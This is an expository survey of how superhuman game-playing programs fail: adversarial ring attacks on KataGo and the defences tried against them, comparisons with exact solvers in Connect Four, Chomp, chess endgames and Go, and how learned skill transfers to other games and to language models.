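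In the positions that KataGo misjudges, its own stones form a large ring around an enemy group that is alive or has enough liberties to win a capturing race. More enemy stones close in from outside. KataGo often has time to save the ring, but it rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the opponent captures all of it.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and learned in much the same way as KataGo, with two changes:

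- It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn, and trained only on its own moves.
- When its tree search needed a reply from KataGo, it took one from KataGo's policy network instead of its own.

A random player would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the adversary first faced early versions without search. It faced stronger opponents as it won more often.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass when that would end the game with the adversary ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary learned to capture rings. Training the new adversary used about 14 percent as much computation as training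 KataGo.

The ring attack also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits, over 2,000 times as many, take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two results have margins of error of 11 to 12 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3 percent is too large for that. More search helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits.

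In a typical game where KataGo loses an encircling group, it estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses just one move before the group is captured. A search that stops before the capture relies on the value network, which misjudges nearly every position the search reaches in the same way, so averaging the evaluations doesn't correct the error.

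The adversary loses to human amateurs, and searching more than 600 positions per move didn't improve its results against KataGo. Since KataGo beats professionals, the adversary's wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

Other superhuman programs share that weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win almost no games, and its search wrongly predicted that both opponents would reply like KataGo.

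Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes Pelrine as calling the method "not completely trivial" but "not super-difficult" to learn.

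Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a very large head start. By contrast, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, received two handicap stones in a 2026 match against KataGo. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that Shin lost the first game and won the next two. The ring attack therefore gives a player a much larger advantage than ordinary skill does. The attack also can't depend on one memorised sequence of moves, since Pelrine and others have used it against several programs.

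### Counting liberties round a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested how the network might make this mistake. The networks that Wang and colleagues attacked are convolutional, so most of their calculations combine information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network has to pass information from stone to stone over many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

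If the count arriving at a stone from the east is three, and the stone touches one more liberty to the north, the count passed on to the west is four. Counts travel in the opposite direction at the same time. In a line of stones, or a group that branches like a tree, each liberty is counted along only one route to a given stone, so adding up the incoming counts gives the right total.

If a network counted liberties by passing them from stone to stone, it could count the same liberty several times in a ring, because each one can arrive from both directions and then go round again. For example, a ring of 24 stones might have five liberties, each next to a different stone. After 24 layers, a stone with no liberties of its own would have received five from each side, or ten in total, and after 48 layers it would have received 20. If the enemy group inside has seven liberties, the ring loses the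 race because it really has five, but a network that counted ten would rate it as safe.

Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1 percent of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for another reason. The simple method would therefore work in the rest, and training would do little to replace it with a more complicated one. Wu is more than 70 percent confident that the combination of convolution and scarce examples is the main cause, even if some details are wrong.

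The best support for the theory comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged Wu's test positions. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the online essay that Wu was answering, presents KataGo's success on simpler problems with liberties inside a group as a reason to doubt that the theory is complete. Wu replies that this success supports the theory, since those problems contain no large ring.

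Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network by comparing its activations on a ring position with those on a position where a single-stone change broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels diverged strongly in layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed those channels in a similar way to breaking the ring.

This fits Wu's view that the ring itself matters, and we would expect a late difference if information needs many layers to travel round the ring. But many other calculations also need many layers, and the experiment doesn't show that the network counts any liberty twice. A more direct test would find activations that track the number of liberties and check whether they grow too large on rings. According to a comment in the same discussion, one group of interpretability researchers studied a problem related to liberty counting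 but made little progress.

### Three defences

If Wu is right that convolution and scarce examples both contribute to the error, a different kind of network or more training on rings should help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested both remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

**Training from ring positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. They later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The training soon stopped the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that adversary in 94.1 percent of games without using any search. Tseng and colleagues tested networks from December 2023 and May 2024.

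The researchers trained KataGo against the adversary, retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

In a transformer, any point on the board can receive information from any other in a single layer, so the network doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer by self-play. With 32,768 visits per move, it played about as well as the top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

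They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
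| KataGo after nine rounds | final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | same separately trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary. Every defence failed against at least one new attack, although the nine rounds of training gave real protection. The separately trained adversary used less than 5 percent of the computation used for the defended program, but it became almost useless when KataGo searched more.

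The gift attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, and doesn't involve a ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and needs to capture one back, but the rule makes the recapture illegal. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions don't change with the version of the superko rule. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games, where the rule rarely matters. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

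### Self-play or scarce examples

The transformer's failure shows that Wu's mechanism isn't the whole cause. The mechanism may still explain the failure in convolutional networks, and Wu had said before the test that a transformer might do better or worse. Even the original adversary, trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer when it used 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

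Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may settle on a flawed way of judging groups that works in its own games, because neither side explores the unusual positions that would expose the flaw. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

There is evidence that the weakness can arise without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network for 19-by-19 Go on a million games between strong human players. In 720 games started from 24 positions that already contained rings, the network lost to the original adversary 70.4 percent of the time. Some of those losses may reflect generally weak play, as the network was fairly small. Still, human games resemble self-play games in one relevant way,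 since large rings are rare in both.

Ju and colleagues also tested a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. Trained on the same human games, it lost only 23.9 percent of the time. This suggests that a network's design does affect how well it learns from scarce examples. However, they didn't train a new adversary against it, and new adversaries defeated Tseng and colleagues' defences.

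Scarcity doesn't fully explain the weakness either, because KataGo remained vulnerable after training on many rings. Wu points out that rings can differ in size, the number and type of eyes, the liberties of each group, and whether the group inside is alive. Ordinary races to capture are just as varied, but self-play produces large numbers of them. The network doesn't transfer enough of what it learns from these races to rings, so it has to learn many kinds of ring fight separately.

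In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved" because some untested combination of features can always expose another mistake. The KataGo project has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often but gives no results for encircling groups.

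### The concept of a connected group

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the original attack, argues more broadly that such systems "understand" only the specific situations they have been exposed to and can't generalise in ways that people find easy. His argument appears in a Financial Times report reposted in the Lowdown Blog's *Rumors of humanity's irrelevance may be premature* (2023). Marcus similarly writes in *David beats Go-liath* that deep learning doesn't imply any conceptual depth.

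In Go, the missing concept would be the connected group. Two stones belong to the same group if a chain of touching stones of their colour joins them. This definition applies equally to lines, branches and rings. Someone who understands it can count each liberty once, even in a shape they have never seen. KataGo's code must already apply the definition to remove captured groups correctly. Programmers wrote that code, but the network has to learn its own way to judge whether a group will survive.

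The transformer's failure fits Russell's explanation better than Wu's, because Russell's doesn't depend on convolution. The nine rounds of attack and defence also support Russell's explanation. Each new adversary used a slightly different ring, often around a group of a different shape. People would barely notice the differences and could defend against all the versions about equally well, but the trained network repeatedly failed against the next one.

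However, the claim is too strong if taken literally. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so KataGo constantly has to evaluate new ones, and it usually judges groups in them extremely well. The activations in layer 26 also show that the network responds to whether a ring is closed, so it can detect at least some of the relevant difference and still misjudge the group. The evidence fits a network that has learned something close to the concept of a group, accurate for nearly all the shapes in its training games, but not a rule that covers every shape.

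### Ladders and small changes to the board

Go programs have had similar trouble with ladders, the zigzag chases that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. ELF OpenGo's developers reported this weakness in their program, even though it won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

To test what their two networks had learned about ladders, Ju and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained a small additional output to predict whether the threatened stones would escape. The stones escaped in half of the examples. On 166,500 new ladders, the convolutional network's output was right 59.2 percent of the time and the mixed network's 80.0 percent. Predictions close to zero counted as wrong, so 59.2 percent can't be compared directly with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A player who followed the forced moves to the end would get every ladder right.

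KataGo's programmers reduced the problem by writing code that calculates which stones a ladder can capture and gives the network the answer as an input. The network learned to use the result of a deduction that people had supplied, as with the elimination of impossible pieces in Ataraxos. Leela Zero's network learned some ability to read ladders itself. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports that a very small set of the network's components is causally responsible for how it judges ladders.

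Small changes to the board can also cause errors. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lan and colleagues (2022) added two carefully chosen moves to positions. The moves barely changed the winning chances KataGo estimated with 800 search visits, but they made KataGo play badly with fewer than 50.

This is weaker evidence than the ring attack. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and the altered history made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. A real opponent can't choose KataGo's moves. The extra search also largely corrected the mistakes, while the ring attack worked even when KataGo searched with 10 million visits.

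### How much the weakness matters

Rings hardly affect ordinary play. In professional Go, Wu knows of a notable case only every few years, and it usually makes the Go news. A program can therefore be far stronger than any human without judging rings correctly. But the adversary can start from an empty board and lead KataGo into a ring in game after game, whereas some Nim positions can't be reached against a program that opens correctly. KataGo's strength from the starting position depends on its opponents playing more or less normally.

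People also misjudge some groups. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu describes the two-headed dragon, a ring-shaped group that survives even though both its eyes look false. A common rule of thumb calls an eye false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, but this rule fails for rings. People often misjudge this one at first, but a few examples are usually enough for them to understand why it lives.

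The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because the adversary could play huge numbers of games against an opponent that never adapted, which nobody can do to a human champion. In the discussion that Wu joined, one participant argued that beating the chess champion Magnus Carlsen using millions of queries to a simulation would hardly count as a fair win. Another expected that only a very strong player could exploit any weaknesses found this way. An amateur can exploit KataGo's weakness, and novices can quickly learn to defend against the attack.

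KataGo can learn to stop any fixed attack with fairly little computation. During the nine rounds, it quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each adversary it trained on, given 256 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

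## Strong play compared with perfect play

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to exploit it. In smaller games, they can look for mistakes directly by checking each move against an oracle. An oracle is an exact solver that gives a position's result under perfect play and the moves that preserve that result.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs on two such games. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The first player can force a win, but only by starting in the central column.

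Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing one square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. The first player can force a win on any board with more than one square. To see why, suppose the second player could always win. Then the second player would have a winning reply even if the first player took only the bottom-right square. But that reply, made as the opening move, would also have removed the bottom-right square, so the first player could have made it first and reached the same position. This proof doesn't give the winning move, and nobody knows a simple rule for finding it on most rectangular boards, so the oracle works it out position by position.

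Training was short, at 7,000 games of self-play for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. Kong and colleagues trained each version three times from different random starts. The trained programs then played 60 games against themselves, and the researchers compared every move with the oracle's. They also tested a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

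| Game | Training | Moves matching the oracle | Flawless games | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | self-play plus oracle moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | self-play with earlier positions shown | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | self-play plus oracle moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
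| Chomp, 10 by 11 | self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | self-play with earlier positions shown | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | self-play plus oracle moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The researchers counted a Connect Four move as correct only if it won as fast as possible or, in a lost position, held out as long as possible, so the percentages don't show how often a program threw away a win or a draw. In one sample game, the program made eight wrong moves out of 39 by this standard, five of which changed the result. The most serious was the opening move, which turned a won game into a lost one.

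In Chomp, the researchers scored only positions that the player to move could win, and they counted any winning move as correct. Without oracle moves, every game on both rectangular boards began with a losing move. In the sample games, the program found winning moves reliably only after most of the board was gone.

The program did much better on square boards, where a simple rule exists. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. This is the same copying strategy as in Nim with two heaps. In sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the program trained by self-play opened this way and copied every move. However, it was playing against itself, and the opposing side took only one square at a time, so these games don't show whether it would have copied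 a larger bite.

Showing the program the three most recent positions, as Riis had suggested for Nim, gave no improvement. A move in Chomp can remove a large part of the board, and nobody knows how to find a winning reply by comparing successive positions, as one can in Nim. Riis's successful networks also learned from correct answers, while the Chomp program learned from self-play.

### The network or the training signal

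The programs trained on oracle moves used the same network design and the same amount of search as the ones that failed. The only change was an added loss term that rewarded the network for giving high probability to the oracle's moves. On the 10-by-11 board, these programs played a winning move in all 793 positions that offered one. So the network's capacity doesn't explain why programs trained by self-play alone lost the win on the first move every time. The training signal is a more likely cause. But the oracle had already solved the game, so this success isn't evidence that self-play could find the same moves unaided.

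Sixty flawless games are also far from showing that the program plays perfectly. After the correct opening, the second player was always in a lost position, and the program faced only the replies that a copy of itself would choose. In random positions it missed the win 6 times out of 35, as we would expect from a champion that isn't an expert. On the 9-by-10 board the pattern was reversed, and the program made no mistakes in 34 random positions but at least one in 26 of the 60 games. The samples are too small to support a strong conclusion, since a program that made mistakes in 8 percent of random positions would still get all 34 right about one time in 17.

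Oracle moves helped less in Connect Four. The network may have been too small or the training too short, and the loss function still rewarded the network for copying its own search. Clausen, Reichhuber and colleagues removed that reward in *Improvements to Increase the Efficiency of the AlphaZero Algorithm* by training networks on solver moves alone. Trained on 800,000 positions, their largest network chose the solver's move in 93.5 percent of new positions, and a network a quarter of the size did so in 92.4 percent. Extra capacity therefore made little difference, and the network fell well short of perfect play even when it was trained on perfect moves.

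#### Wins that should have been losses

The sample game of Connect Four also shows how self-play can produce bad training data. After the losing opening, both sides made further mistakes, and the first player won. AlphaZero's training method would label the position after that opening as good for the first player. In the 60 games, the player to move was losing in 814 positions but went on to win from 117 of them.

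In Chomp this happened in only 15 of 487 lost positions on the 9-by-10 board, but the opposite error, losing from a winning position, was much more common. The loser always moves last, so the eventual loser was to move in at least half of the 1,287 positions, or 644. Only 472 of those were truly lost, so at least 172 of the 800 winning positions ended in a loss. Training on these games would therefore label more than a fifth of the winning positions as losses. These figures come from games played after training, and the share was probably higher earlier on.

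A different training target can reduce this problem without an oracle. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, 2026) trained a network to estimate values without tree search. For each position, the program tries every legal move, evaluates the resulting positions, and uses the value of the best move as the training target. Suppose a player overlooks an immediate win and later loses. AlphaZero's target for that position is −1, while this method's target is +1, because the program tries the winning move and scores it by the rules of the game. Over many rounds of training, exact results from the ends of games spread backwards to earlier positions, much as they do in minimax.

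Boige and colleagues compared the two methods on Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex. They gave both methods the same number of training examples and used exact solvers in the comparison. The simpler method learned more accurate values, even when AlphaZero used 512 search passes per move. AlphaZero's search made fewer mistakes when it used those values. Looking only one move ahead, the simpler program beat AlphaZero at Hex and narrowly lost to it at Connect Four. The programs played each opening from both sides, so two perfect players would have tied overall. The simpler program must therefore still make mistakes in Connect Four, and AlphaZero must make them in Hex.

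Other self-play programs have done better at Connect Four than those of Kong and colleagues. According to a summary of *Connect Four AlphaZero from Scratch*, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and trained a program in three hours that beat a perfect solver in seven of eight games when moving first. Beating a perfect solver requires playing a move that preserves the win at every turn. Eight games from the starting position are evidence of strong play, but they don't test how the program plays from other positions.

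### Chess endings and Go endgames

Nobody has solved chess, but endgame tablebases give the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero on all non-trivial positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

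They tested an early network, from a version of Leela rated 1,717, and a fully trained one, from a version rated 3,062. The following error rates combine six types of four-piece ending, with 20.6 million positions in total:

| Network | Without search | With 400 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Fully trained | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the fully trained network made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. More than half were in endings where each side has a king and a pawn. The network made none in the three-piece endings.

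Haque and colleagues sorted positions by how many moves it takes to force mate and found that the network alone made more mistakes at mate lengths with few positions. We would expect this if its accuracy depends on how often it has seen similar positions in training. Search corrected all the mistakes in positions with a short path to mate, but some remained at greater lengths. A search of 400 positions can't cover every reply in a mate that takes dozens of moves, so even correct choices in those endings still rely on the network's estimates.

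Search sometimes made the choice of move worse. In one position, the network gave a winning pawn move a slightly higher prior (35.6 percent) than a king move that only draws (34.8 percent). But it rated the position after the king move more highly, and the search chose the king move until it had made more than 2,000 visits. In another position, the network and the search both chose a drawing move, and the search switched to a winning one only after about 12,000 visits.

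Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, extended the comparison to five-piece endings. They set Leela to a rating of 2,850 to match Stockfish. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32 percent of the winning positions and 1.07 percent of the drawn ones. Stockfish's network did slightly worse, at 1.47 and 1.67 percent.

These rates are several times higher than those for the fully trained network in the earlier study, so they depend heavily on the version tested. Some of the mistakes are still surprising. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Leela's network missed the win in 1.14 percent of positions, and in about half of those the pawn was under attack. Both engines made far fewer mistakes when they searched 400 positions, in the endings where Sadmine and colleagues tried it.

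Go has no such tables, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But late in a game, the undecided parts of the board often stop affecting each other. An exact solver can then analyse each part separately and combine the results using combinatorial game theory. Haque, Husna and colleagues used such a solver in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* to test KataGo on 120 positions that White can win by half a point. With a search of 100 positions per move, KataGo won 109 of the 120 games as White against the solver. The solver won all 120 as White.

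More search helped only a little. In one position, KataGo's network gave the only winning move a prior probability of 10 percent and three losing moves 35, 17 and 11 percent. As the search grew to 200,000 positions, it kept switching between the losing moves and never chose the winning one. It estimated the chance of winning at 30 to 34 percent, although perfect play guaranteed a win. A prior of 10 percent is high enough for the search to try the move early, so the error was probably in the value estimates.

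### Searches that end in a proof

A learned network can also guide a search that produces a proof. The proof, called a solution tree, contains one winning move for each of the winner's turns and every legal reply for each of the opponent's turns. It has the same form as the table of Black's replies in Nim.

Proof-number search looks for such a tree by estimating how much work remains. As *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) explains, a position's proof number is the smallest number of unsettled positions that the search would have to prove are wins to prove that this one is too. An unexamined position has a proof number of 1, a proven win 0, and a proven failure infinity. When it is the winner's turn, the proof number is the minimum over the possible moves, because one good move is enough. When it is the opponent's turn, it is the sum over the replies, because the proof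 must cover all of them.

Suppose White has two moves, A and B. Black has three unexamined replies to A, so A's proof number is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Black has two replies to B, and the search has already proved that White beats one of them, so B's proof number is 0 + 1 = 1. White's position gets the smaller number, 1, and the search examines the remaining reply to B. If that reply refutes B, B's number becomes infinite and the search turns to A. A second set of numbers measures the work needed to show that White can't win, using the sum over White's moves and the minimum over Black's replies.

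Monte Carlo tree search can also build such a tree if programmers adapt it to mark proven positions. The network's estimates then determine which positions the search examines, but they don't count as proof.

#### Life and death in Go

In a life-and-death problem, a Go player has to save a group of stones or kill the opponent's. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that prove the answers on a full 19-by-19 board. The programs count a line of play as a success when the group is unconditionally alive, meaning the opponent couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. They check this with an exact test that doesn't use the network.

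The main difficulty is that the opponent could reply almost anywhere on the board. The solver handles this by finding a relevance zone, an area that contains everything the winning strategy depends on. Suppose White is trying to keep a group alive, and Black plays in a distant corner. White answers with a move that makes the group unconditionally alive, and the zone is the small area around that group. The same answer works against every other Black move outside the zone, so the solver only has to examine Black's moves inside it. This lets the solver refute hundreds of replies with one argument and still produce a proof.

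The solver can also store the arrangement of stones in a zone and recognise it in other positions, whatever the rest of the board looks like. This lets it reuse conclusions to a limited extent, which AlphaZero's search cannot do. In one problem, the solver spent most of its time on an unpromising move, but the patterns it proved there also applied after the right move. It needed 12,566 positions to finish the proof with stored patterns and 373,086 without them.

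Shih and colleagues used 106 problems from a well-known book by the Go master Cho Chikun. An earlier solver, which needed people to mark the relevant area, had solved 11 of them. Relevance zones raised the number to 68, with a limit of five minutes per problem, and stored patterns raised it to 83.

The network that guided these searches was sometimes badly wrong. In one problem that Black wins, it rated a position at 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to +1. The solution used a rare technique in which a player lets some stones be captured and then plays on the points they occupied. The search gradually corrected the estimate and proved the right answer. In another problem, the book gives one correct first move, but the solver proved that a different move also works.

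However, a proof shows only that a move achieves the goal the programmers set. In a third problem, the solver saved the group with a move that the book counts as a failure because it secures less territory than the book's answer. The programmers had set survival as the goal, so both moves were correct.

#### Solving a small board

*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) applies similar methods to 7-by-7 Killall-Go. Black starts with two stones and wins by killing everything White plays, while White needs only one safe group. Go experts believe White can win, but proving it means finding a winning reply to every Black move, including terrible ones. AlphaZero-style networks are least reliable in the positions that follow terrible moves, because good players rarely reach them in self-play.

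The researchers trained the network to predict how many positions the solver will have to examine to finish a proof, rather than who will win, so the search favours wins it can prove by examining fewer positions. They also kept training the network while the solver ran, using new self-play games that started from positions the search had just reached. The network could safely forget what it had learned about other parts of the game, because the solver had already stored the proofs.

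On 16 openings, each three moves long, the solver examined 62 billion positions with a fixed network and took almost 12 days in total. Continuing to train the network reduced this to 13.5 billion positions and less than three days, using the same number of graphics processors. The extra training helped most on the hardest openings, but three easy ones took slightly longer.

In one position, two White moves both win, and the original network gave them priors of 0.42 and 0.13. The solver with the fixed network concentrated on the first move and examined 1.63 billion positions before it finished. The other solver's network learned during the search that the second move was easier to prove, and that solver finished after 136 million positions. Both proofs are valid, and the better network only reduced the number of positions examined.

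*Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (2024) describes a solver of this kind part by part. The network contributes speed, and the other parts guarantee the result:

| Part of the solver | Source | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Which moves to try first | training | the proof takes longer |
| Estimated cost of a proof | training | the proof takes longer |
| Legal moves and captures | programmers | the result may be false |
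| Test for unconditional life | programmers | the result may be false |
| Relevance zones | programmers | the result may be false |

A bad enough network can still prevent a proof by making the search too slow to finish. Wu and colleagues left out some openings because neither solver could prove them within a day. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) still describes the White win on the full 7-by-7 board as something experts believe. The largest board anyone had solved for ordinary Go by 2023 was 5 by 6. KataGo plays far better than any human on the 19-by-19 board, which has about twelve times as many points, but no existing method could prove who wins there.

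## Whether skill learned in games carries over to other tasks

AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, but researchers have tested whether a trained network can handle a new task. Some moved game-playing networks to altered or different games, and others trained language models on games and then gave them mathematics problems.

### Altered rules and boards

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Kansky and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a network on standard Breakout with A3C, a reinforcement learning method that uses no tree search, and tested it on altered versions without retraining. They compared it with their own system, also called Schema Networks, which learns short rules about what makes objects move, disappear or score points, and plans with them. Both systems received the positions of the objects as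 input.

| Version of Breakout | A3C's average score | Schema Networks' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Extra wall in the middle | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Without A3C's score on the standard game, we can't tell how far its performance fell, and some of these low scores may reflect weak play in general. Schema Networks had trained only on a miniature Breakout, so even the standard game was new to it. Its rules about how the ball bounces held in every version, so it only needed a new plan. A3C had learned which action to take in each situation, and those actions no longer suited the layout. However, Schema Networks depended on people to pick out the objects, and the games involved no chance.

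Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with AlphaZero-style programs in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They used networks that accept boards of any size and trained each on one game for 20 hours. Each network then played a game it hadn't trained on against a network that had. If training on a different game were just as good, the network without training on the game being played would win about half the time.

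| Change | Win rate without retraining |
|---|---|
| From a smaller board to a larger one | often above 50%, up to 100% |
| From a larger board to a smaller one | mostly below 50%, but often above 0% |
| Different board shape or winning condition | rarely much above 0% |
| From Minishogi, a small version of shogi, to shogi | 97% |
| Between most other pairs of different games | close to 0% |

Games on small boards are quicker, so those networks completed more training in 20 hours. The 97 percent therefore partly reflects how little the other network had learned about full shogi in that time.

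Soemers and colleagues then trained the transferred networks for another 20 hours on the new game. Many ended up about as strong as networks trained only on that game, and many were stronger. A few were much weaker, including several that had moved to ordinary Hex from versions where only diagonal connections count. Draws are common in some of those versions and impossible in Hex, so the value network may have had to unlearn its earlier predictions. Because the game software supplied the correct rules throughout, the search still worked in the new game, but the learned judgement often didn't carry over, as with Halina's variants of Go.

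#### Unfamiliar chess positions

A network without search or built-in rules has to learn even which moves are legal. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves. They used training data that excluded positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as three white queens on the board. They then tested the network on unfamiliar positions without retraining it.

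| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

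Agreement with Stockfish is a harsh measure for starting positions, where several moves are about equally good. The network almost always made legal moves, even on boards where it played poorly. All four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles moved a pinned piece, which exposed its own king to check. It had learned something close to the rules of chess, though a program that applied the rules exactly would have made no illegal moves.

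The network's results in full games depended on its opponents. On Lichess, it was rated 1,550 at standard chess and 1,571 at Chess960. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at standard chess but fifth at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, which Chess960 makes useless, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

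The network did worst at Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It was rated 1,178 on Lichess and came last in the tournament, winning 31 of 250 games as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but its results table implies 45, and 76 is the total for both colours.

### Language models that practise games

A language model can play a game described in text by writing out some reasoning and then a move, so reinforcement learning can train it on the results of its games. The trained model can still answer other questions, so researchers can test whether playing games has made it better at mathematics.

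In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a deck of three. The only reward was the result of the game. The researchers then averaged each model's scores on eight tests: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects. As a control, they trained the same models to imitate a larger model's moves in 25,000 winning games.

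| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Kuhn poker alone raised the first model to 43.4, so the other two games added little. The choice of opponent mattered more. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but the gains levelled off as the model in training learned to exploit its opponent. Training against random moves failed completely.

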